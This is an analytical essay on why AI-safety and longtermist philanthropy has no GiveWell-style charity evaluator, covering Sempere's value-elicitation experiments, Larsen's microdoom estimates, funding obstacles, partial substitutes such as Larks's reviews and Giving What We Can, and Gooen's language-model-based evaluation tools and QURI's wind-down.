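Sempere had been trying out narrow units since 2020, when he made a scale for research in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* (Sempere, 2020). The scale ran from 1 to 1,000,000 in multiples of ten, with Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory at the top. Sempere found it easier to move up and down this scale than to compare a blog post directly with a foundational paper.

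*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports inconsistent estimates from six researchers whom Sempere respected, including Gooen. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works in pairs. One researcher judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. The most valuable work was worth about 130,000 times the least valuable by one researcher's estimates, and about 4 trillion times by another's.

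The researchers did put the works in a fairly similar order, which is enough to choose between two projects that cost the same. If one costs five times as much as the other, a donor also needs to know whether it is more than five times as valuable, and the experiment did not reliably establish that. Sempere had planned to average the researchers' answers into a shared unit, but after seeing them he wanted a better method first.

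Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants. Five of them valued each grant by two methods, each time giving a range they were 90 percent sure of. In 19 of the 45 cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion, the group mostly agreed. They may have learned from one another or deferred to the most persuasive members, and Sempere took the agreement as only a weak sign of accuracy. He had also picked participants he trusted and given them a briefing that included some of his own opinions.

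One of the grants had gone to GovAI, which Sempere had praised in 2021, when it was part of FHI. GovAI hoped to see people in positions where they could put safety strategies into practice, and its Allan Dafoe did become head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind. This is some support for the 2021 judgment, though it doesn't show that Dafoe made AI safer there. Sempere tried to put a number on it:

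- a 12 percent chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with humanlike abilities across the board, before 2030
- a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain
- a 90 percent chance that DeepMind is then the builder
- an improvement of 5 percentage points, from 50 to 55, in the chance that it goes well

Multiplied together, these come to 0.16 percent. Sempere published 0.081 percent, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50 percent, which the 5 points already take into account. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, he got 0.52 percent. Most of the uncertainty is in the 5 points, which he based mainly on Dafoe's job. He thought a better estimate could be below half a point or above five. One reviewer thought the result was too optimistic and said the calculation had missed GovAI's main benefit, bringing people into the field.

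The blogger Scott Alexander tried to find conversion factors by survey. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked 50 people with experience in AI alignment to value various things relative to one extra technical safety researcher. The median answer equated one researcher with giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker. By the same method, improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about $8.1 million, or 32.5 people making good explanatory videos. One commenter called this extremely implausible, given the US government's power over the leading AI companies. Another would have chosen the videos, and said that any clarification of "5 percent" would change the answer wildly. Alexander recommended the figures only as a very rough starting point.

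### Feedback loops and reversed signs

Better surveys won't help if nobody can ever check the answers. One commenter on Eevee's question about a longtermist charity evaluator argued that this is the basic problem, because a malaria charity can count deaths but nobody can observe how much a project reduced the risk of extinction. The commenter thought an evaluator could only judge people's track records and reasoning, which funders already do.

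Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics early, replied that people can check a project's earlier steps. For example, his team can test how much of a virus shows up in genetic sequencing data when a given share of people are infected, or whether it can spot a known virus without being told what to look for. The commenter conceded that biosecurity might be unusually easy to check, but said people would still have to guess how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how much early detection reduces the risk, and how large that risk is to begin with. Kaufman's answer therefore supports comparisons within a field much more than comparisons between fields. His tests can show which of two detection methods works better, but not whether the better one is a better use of money than AI safety research.

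Stuart Buck, another participant, thought the question was impossible to answer, because nobody can run one Earth with a project and another without it, and a funder can justify any grant by adjusting the probabilities. Someone replied that good evidence could exist for parts of the problem, such as climate models of a nuclear winter, and that global health has uncertain steps too. Researchers know that deworming pills remove worms, but they still argue over whether treated children earn more as adults. This reply is a fair objection to "impossible", but it doesn't answer Buck's worry about adjusting the probabilities. A funder that publishes its probabilities at least lets other people see the adjustments.

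A reader of the five-step proposal worried most about considerations that switch a project's estimated impact from good to bad, or back again. For example, research that makes AI systems easier to control may do harm by leading companies to deploy them sooner, but perhaps that is good after all if earlier deployment teaches regulators something. The reader saw no reason why such reversals should stop, and an evaluator who misses the last one will recommend the opposite of the right action. Even without reversals, the reader expected honest estimates to span seven or more orders of magnitude and include some harm, so most projects would look alike and donors would just go by the average.

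Sempere answered that the reversals exist whether or not anyone writes down numbers, which only make them more visible. The reader was not fully satisfied, because people may trust a bad model over a better hunch. Sempere said that grantmakers would simply need the skill to combine models with hunches. He also thought that a decent system could at least rule out obvious dead ends early, citing Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants, though these were not longtermist.

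### Larsen's microdooms

Thomas Larsen, then a guest fund manager at the LTFF, thought even rough numbers were better than "just trust us". In the discussion of Eevee's question, he made two estimates in microdooms (one-in-a-million reductions in the probability of an AI catastrophe).

The first was for a campaign to regulate the training of the most advanced AI systems. Larsen gave the law a 4 percent chance of passing and guessed that, if passed, it would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That makes 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

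The second was for a year of research by an average graduate of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. He assumed that the field had put in 3,000 person-years of work and solved 1 percent of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs to avoid catastrophe. An average year of work is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.67 microdooms. (He wrote 1.6.)

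Changing one guess at a time gives very different answers:

| Estimate | Calculation | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Law, as Larsen estimated it | 4% × 1% | 400 |
| Law, if it makes things worse | 4% × −5% | −2,000 |
| Research, as Larsen estimated it | 50% × 1% ÷ 3,000 | 1.67 |
| Research, with 1,000 person-years so far | 50% × 1% ÷ 1,000 | 5 |
| Research, with 0.1% of the problem solved | 50% × 0.1% ÷ 3,000 | 0.17 |

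Larsen himself suggested −5 percent as the effect if companies captured the new regulator. If a law that passes has a one-in-six chance of that outcome and otherwise does the good he expected, its expected benefit is zero. The estimate of 1,000 person-years is also his, from multiplying ten years by an average of 100 people. He thought the result seemed low and arbitrarily tripled it.

At face value, the campaign is worth 240 years of one person's research. But Larsen was comparing a whole campaign with one person's year, so if the campaign took 240 people working for a year, the two would be equally valuable per person. The research figure is also an average over everything the field has done, and the next researcher may contribute more or less. Larsen called both estimates terrible, and thought most of a new researcher's value might come from learning to do better work later. But he believed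 that spending ten hours on each estimate would narrow the uncertainty a lot.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a different model, which its author called "extremely naive and simple". It starts with 350 people in the field and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. A logarithmic curve through those numbers gives the same result, and on that curve the value of a career falls to about 5 microdooms once the field has 3,500 people. Larsen's 1.67 microdooms a year would add up to 50 over a 30-year career. The close match is probably a coincidence, since a different guess about past progress or the size of the field could change either figure tenfold.

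The commenter who had raised the feedback problem liked the idea slightly more after seeing Larsen's numbers, but doubted that ten hours would help much. Calling alignment "50%" of what humanity needs could mean that solving it halves the risk, or that it is half of the work, in which case solving it might reduce the risk very little until somebody does the other half. The commenter feared that a published total would mislead donors who didn't know about such problems, and preferred that organizations publish their own rough estimates, with the assumptions behind them, for well-informed donors to check.

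## Why has no dedicated evaluator formed, and what has been done instead?

In July 2023, when Eevee asked why longtermism had no counterpart to GiveWell, several of the people who might have built one replied. Gooen gave six reasons:

1. Most of the money comes from very few funders, whereas GiveWell serves many small donors. Longtermism had also rarely been short of money, so the attitude was "we might as well fund everything".
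2. Few strong candidates wanted to start an evaluator. They preferred to work at Open Philanthropy or directly on the problems.
3. No large group of donors seemed interested in paying for evaluation.
4. People in the field are friendly with one another and rarely evaluate each other candidly.
5. Opinions about particular projects rest on intuition and can seem arbitrary, especially in AI, so an evaluator would have few agreed standards to apply.
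6. Some people think nothing in AI safety is very promising yet. They are trying many things and hoping that strong research programs will emerge.

The lack of an evaluator may partly explain the shortage of small donors. One commenter cited it as a reason they hadn't moved any donations to longtermist causes. If people in AI safety are trying many things in the hope that something works, they need somebody to check what worked, so Gooen's last reason is closer to an argument for an evaluator.

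Eevee thought an evaluator could avoid the disagreements about AI by judging research quality and workplace culture and leaving donors to choose which problem mattered most. Someone asked in reply how many subfields have an agreed standard for research quality. The inconsistent estimates that Sempere got from six researchers in 2022 suggest that this subfield doesn't have one.

Sempere mostly agreed with Gooen, but said it had been a mistake not to invest more in longtermist evaluation seven years earlier, around 2016. He didn't explain why he chose that date. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, took him to mean that an evaluator might need seven years to become good. In that case, one founded in 2023 would be ready in about 2030, and some donors expect dangerous AI before then.

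Another commenter thought longtermism was the wrong sort of field for an evaluator. In their view, evaluators work best when charities have a track record, do much the same thing for years, belong to a field that changes slowly, and can use more money than they would otherwise get. A new AI safety group may meet none of these conditions, whereas a malaria charity meets them all. The commenter guessed that at least the top fifth of longtermist organizations would get their money anyway, so recommending them would change little.

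This explains well why nobody built a GiveWell-style evaluator with a short list of top charities, but less well why nobody did what Gooen asked for in 2021. A finding about what a 2019 grant achieved doesn't go out of date the way a recommendation does, and someone choosing a job wants to know whether an organization is good even if it has plenty of money.

### Who would pay?

Joel Becker had taken early steps toward an evaluator and reported that a lack of funder interest had been the obstacle so far, though he said this might not reflect on the idea itself. In the same discussion Larsen, the LTFF guest manager, speaking for himself and not for the fund, said he would love to fund such a project if he thought it would be executed well. They can both be right, since funders may want to see a good team that may not form without funding.

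When the director of EA Funds floated paying for more evaluations like Sempere's in 2021, one worry was rewarding people for saying what the fund wanted to hear, or seeming to. One possible solution was to pay $2,000 for any review that scored more than 120 karma on the EA Forum, whatever it concluded. (Karma is the net score from readers' votes, and the threshold would rise if scores in general did.)

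Under this scheme the fund couldn't withhold money from a critic, because it would commit to the price in advance and readers would decide who qualified. But authors would be paid for popularity. They could ask friends to vote, or pick a famous target over an obscure one that needed the scrutiny more. Grantees and fund managers can vote too. The director admitted the scheme was "somewhat gameable" but thought it might be good enough. Evaluators would also have to do all the work before knowing whether they would be paid.

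A commenter in a later discussion suggested that Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and EA Funds set aside 5 percent of every grant for a central evaluation organization. Based on figures in the funders' guide, this levy would raise $300,000 a year from the LTFF's usual $6 million, and $20 million from Coefficient's $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025. That is far more than any evaluator in this field has had to spend. The evaluator would be safer from retaliation over a single bad review, but the funders would have to agree to the levy and could end it.

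Organizations can instead commission evaluations themselves. A researcher who does such work said that many small and medium-sized organizations want to but can't afford it, and the head of one national EA group had only a few thousand to spend. When an organization picks and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator also has a reason to be lenient.

Gooen has at other times blamed a lack of people more than a lack of money. In his experience, funders were fairly positive about public evaluation, but anyone good enough to do it could get a job making grants, and writing public criticism isn't much fun. Someone replied that jobs in the movement are very hard to get, so a paid evaluation post would attract talented applicants, especially if people saw it as a step toward grantmaking. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by advertising such a post.

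### Partial substitutes

Several people and organizations have done parts of an evaluator's job. Giving What We Can, for example, encourages people to pledge part of their income and advises them on where to give it.

| Work | Who pays | What it judges | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks's annual reviews | Larks, in time | AI alignment research and the groups doing it | The full review |
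| Review of the Centre for Effective Altruism | The reviewer, in time, with a chance at a contest prize | The Centre's community-building projects | The full review, mostly about problems |
| Giving What We Can's evaluations | Giving What We Can | How well funds and charity evaluators choose | Reports and verdicts, based partly on private documents |
| Funders' own reports | The funder | The funder's own grants | Usually a short description of each grant |

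Larks stopped after the 2021 edition because the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and Larks couldn't tell how many people they helped. They got a lot of karma, but so did many posts that took much less effort, which suggests that karma would be a poor basis for paying evaluators. Some donors said the reviews had helped them, sometimes years afterward, and Larks learned much later that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had mentioned one. After Larks explained these reasons in 2023, Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, offered to consider a retroactive bounty or to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023. The reviews might have continued if that offer had come two years earlier.

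The most thorough of these efforts was an anonymous review of the Centre for Effective Altruism, written for a 2022 criticism contest. The reviewer examined each of the Centre's community-building projects, using almost entirely public information. The review found that the Centre had repeatedly taken on more than its staff could handle, rarely published evaluations and understated its mistakes. For example, the Centre launched three grant programs in a row with similar problems. In 2018 and 2019, two of them gave out about $2 million of the roughly $6 million the Centre had intended. The reviewer thought things had improved a lot under the managers who took over in 2019.

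The Centre's staff checked a draft for errors, and its head called the review a public service. The Centre told the reviewer that it had not known about some of the problems, and it added many of them to its public list of mistakes. This is good evidence that an outsider can find problems insiders have missed. But the Centre declined to publish its internal evaluation of one failed grant program because it thought publishing would not be worth the staff time. It also put off hiring evaluation staff, partly because Open Philanthropy's broader analysis already suggested that its programs were highly effective. Its head thought the Centre was accountable enough to its board and funders. The reviewer replied that an organization working on a community's behalf should give that community enough information to judge it.

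The reviewer also noticed that EA Funds had taken in roughly $50 million and never published an assessment of its past grants. In a later discussion, someone pointed out Sempere's 2021 evaluation, which the reviewer had never heard of despite having specifically looked into this.

### Giving What We Can and the LTFF

Giving What We Can evaluates the evaluators and funds that donors rely on, rather than the organizations that get the money. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund. It evaluated the LTFF before some others because its own donors had been giving the most there. It also recommended Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, after reviewing public statements and private material such as the reasoning behind a selection of grants (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*). Giving What We Can planned to support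 both funds from its Risks and Resilience Fund, with half of the budget going to Longview's.

These evaluators had more access than Sempere did, but their verdict on the LTFF is weaker than "top-rated" suggests. They acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited information and their own lack of expertise, and said that the LTFF hadn't been set up for this kind of evaluation. They knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker claim than that the fund's grants had worked. Giving What We Can and EA Funds had also both been projects of the Centre for Effective Altruism until they became independent.

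In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can decided not to rely yet on the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by their effect on wellbeing. It stressed that it doubted the reliability of the institute's process, not the quality of its charities. Because Giving What We Can judges how a fund chooses grantees rather than what they produce, its evaluations offer little help to a donor who wants to know whether a particular AI safety group is any good. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, it listed re-evaluating the LTFF and Longview's fund, which it last looked at in 2023, among its next priorities.

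Founders Pledge evaluates individual charities, including some that work on catastrophic risks. One of its researchers placed its method somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell's detailed models. But it covers many fields with a small staff, and it also makes grants itself. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* covers $1.67 million of grants to ten organizations working on global catastrophic risks and describes all ten as "high-impact". They may be, but a fund has little reason to say otherwise when it reports to its donors on its own grants.

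### Why funders publish so little

The simplest reason is the number of grants. An EA Funds employee objected to a comparison with Charity Entrepreneurship, which writes an in-depth report on each charity it helps start, because it helps start only perhaps four to eight a year. The LTFF alone was making about 200 grants a year, and all four EA Funds together about 400. When the LTFF made only 27 grants in a round, its managers had explained them in some detail. If the managers' hours add up to about one full-time job, 200 grants a year leaves roughly one working day per grant, including time spent reading rejected applications. A former LTFF manager regretted the lack of public retrospectives and said they would be near the top of the list, given more time.

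Funders also have to consider how readers will react. One commenter who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses thought they were pretty good, but expected that if they were published, people would search them for errors and Open Philanthropy would have to spend time answering critics, even about mistakes that hadn't affected any decision. Another commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy avoided small donations so that it wouldn't have to justify its grants, when a clear justification was basically impossible.

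GiveWell is a counterexample. It publishes its spreadsheets, critics find fault with them, and it has dropped whole programs when the evidence turned out worse than expected, yet most people trust it more as a result. Nor has saying little protected Open Philanthropy from criticism. People argued fiercely about its grant for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, before it had published even a paragraph of explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GiveWell exists to advise the public, while Open Philanthropy's main audience was a couple who could see any of its work they wanted.

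A cheaper option would be to send each grantee an automatic form that quotes the original application and asks what happened, then audit a few answers at random. The reviewer of the Centre for Effective Altruism didn't much trust self-assessments and preferred even a cursory check by an outsider, such as confirming that the project had taken place at all. Sempere had done roughly this kind of check for 23 grants and got stuck on six.

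### Coefficient's prioritization team

Fear and lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Coefficient Giving had a team with neither problem and closed it. The team's official job was to work out priorities among global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Gooen later learned that Coefficient had restructured the team in mid-2025, and he knew of no public announcement.

The team's last leader replied that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The staff who ran each grant program knew more about their own fields and had better contacts there. So the team helped them with projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants, but did little of what most people would call prioritization. Coefficient's leaders decided that this work wouldn't answer their most important strategic questions, and that the team's members could do more good elsewhere. The former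 leader thought a separate team made more sense in global health, where researchers can study new literatures and build quantitative models. Another research group, which studied questions such as how soon advanced AI might arrive, also wound down in the second half of 2025 as its members left for other jobs.

This counts against the idea that evaluation would prove useful if someone funded it. The team could presumably read files that outsiders never see, and grantmakers still didn't find its work useful enough. But those grantmakers already knew more than the team did. Donors and job-seekers outside Coefficient know much less, and would probably get more from the same work if someone published it. Gooen thought several large prioritization projects would need a team and couldn't see who else would do them.

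### Gooen's automated evaluations

By then Gooen was trying to make evaluation cheap, with hardly any staff. His wiki, which the Foresight Institute calls his main project, covers the AI safety field's organizations, debates and track records. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, writes the pages. A basic page costs $3 to $6, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. Gooen could produce several hundred basic pages for the price of one $2,000 review.

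The pages include many percentages and letter grades. Gooen warned that Claude might well have guessed any that lacked a citation, and he recommended being "a bit paranoid" about specifics. When someone brought up a 36 percent figure from the page on the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, Gooen traced it to a think tank's report. According to the report, eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise. That is 36 percent, but one correct figure is little evidence that the others are correct.

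Even if the wiki's grades are accurate, they will tend to repeat the field's existing opinions, because Gooen wanted the wiki to represent something like the median view among longtermists. Newcomers might learn from them what insiders think, which was part of what Gooen wanted from public ratings, but the grades won't be much of a check on the insiders. The wiki also has pages about Anthropic's potential to fund charitable work, written by a model that Anthropic makes.

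The other tool, described in *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025), is a website that checks documents. It splits a text into chunks and runs separate checks for facts, arithmetic, links, forecasts and fallacies. The fact check searches the web and then has a language model judge the claim. Gooen said the tool raised a significant number of false alarms, so it was suitable for flagging passages for human review but not for publishing verdicts.

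Users agreed that the tool raised false alarms. One user's fact check stated that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp, apparently because it mixed up the number killed with the number alive. The fallacy check flagged another writer's introduction as unsupported because the support came later, in a different chunk of the text. In the LessWrong discussion of *Announcing RoastMyPost*, one user reported that the tool had found two real problems, and another said that simply asking Claude was more useful. A third had quoted a well-known scenario about the future of AI, and the tool's feedback assumed that the writer thought the scenario's fictional company was real. The tool also wrongly stated that two recent AI models did not exist.

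In an invented example, a document makes 100 factual claims, five of which are wrong. The tool catches four of the five errors but also flags 10 of the 95 correct claims, so only four of its 14 flags are real errors. The author can dismiss the other ten in a few minutes, but a donor who compares two organizations by their number of flags will mostly be comparing false alarms.

Gooen's next project, which the Foresight Institute lists for 2026, was to use language models to evaluate longtermist strategy and prioritization documents. Such documents are full of hypothetical scenarios and claims about recent AI, which RoastMyPost handled badly. Newer models may do better, and Gooen planned to switch to them as they came out. The evidence on accuracy consists of his own warnings and scattered reports from users. He had considered a competition to compare people's automated reviews with reviews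 by researchers, which would be a much better test.

### The end of QURI's research

In June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would keep its main software running but do no new research. He was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, having become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. Three years earlier, he had written that people who could evaluate longtermist organizations preferred to work in the field directly, as he was now choosing to do.

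Funding had also been hard to find. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, but the movement's funders were now concentrating on areas like technical AI safety and biological risks. Two funders that had been interested in QURI's kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting program at Coefficient, had closed fairly quickly. Gooen thought donations from people who had made money at Anthropic might change this, but he hadn't seen it happen yet. QURI had argued more persistently than any other group for independence from the main funders, but it had depended on them itself, with past funding from the LTFF and Coefficient Giving.

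Dawn Drescher, who was trying to get back into AI safety grantmaking, offered to take over and estimated it would cost about $1 million over two years. Gooen was encouraging but doubted the money would be easy to raise, and he noted that QURI had no staff and little else to hand over. He said he would keep running RoastMyPost and two tools for building numerical estimates. Foretold, which Sempere had used for his forecasts, had not worked for some time, and Gooen planned to shut it down.
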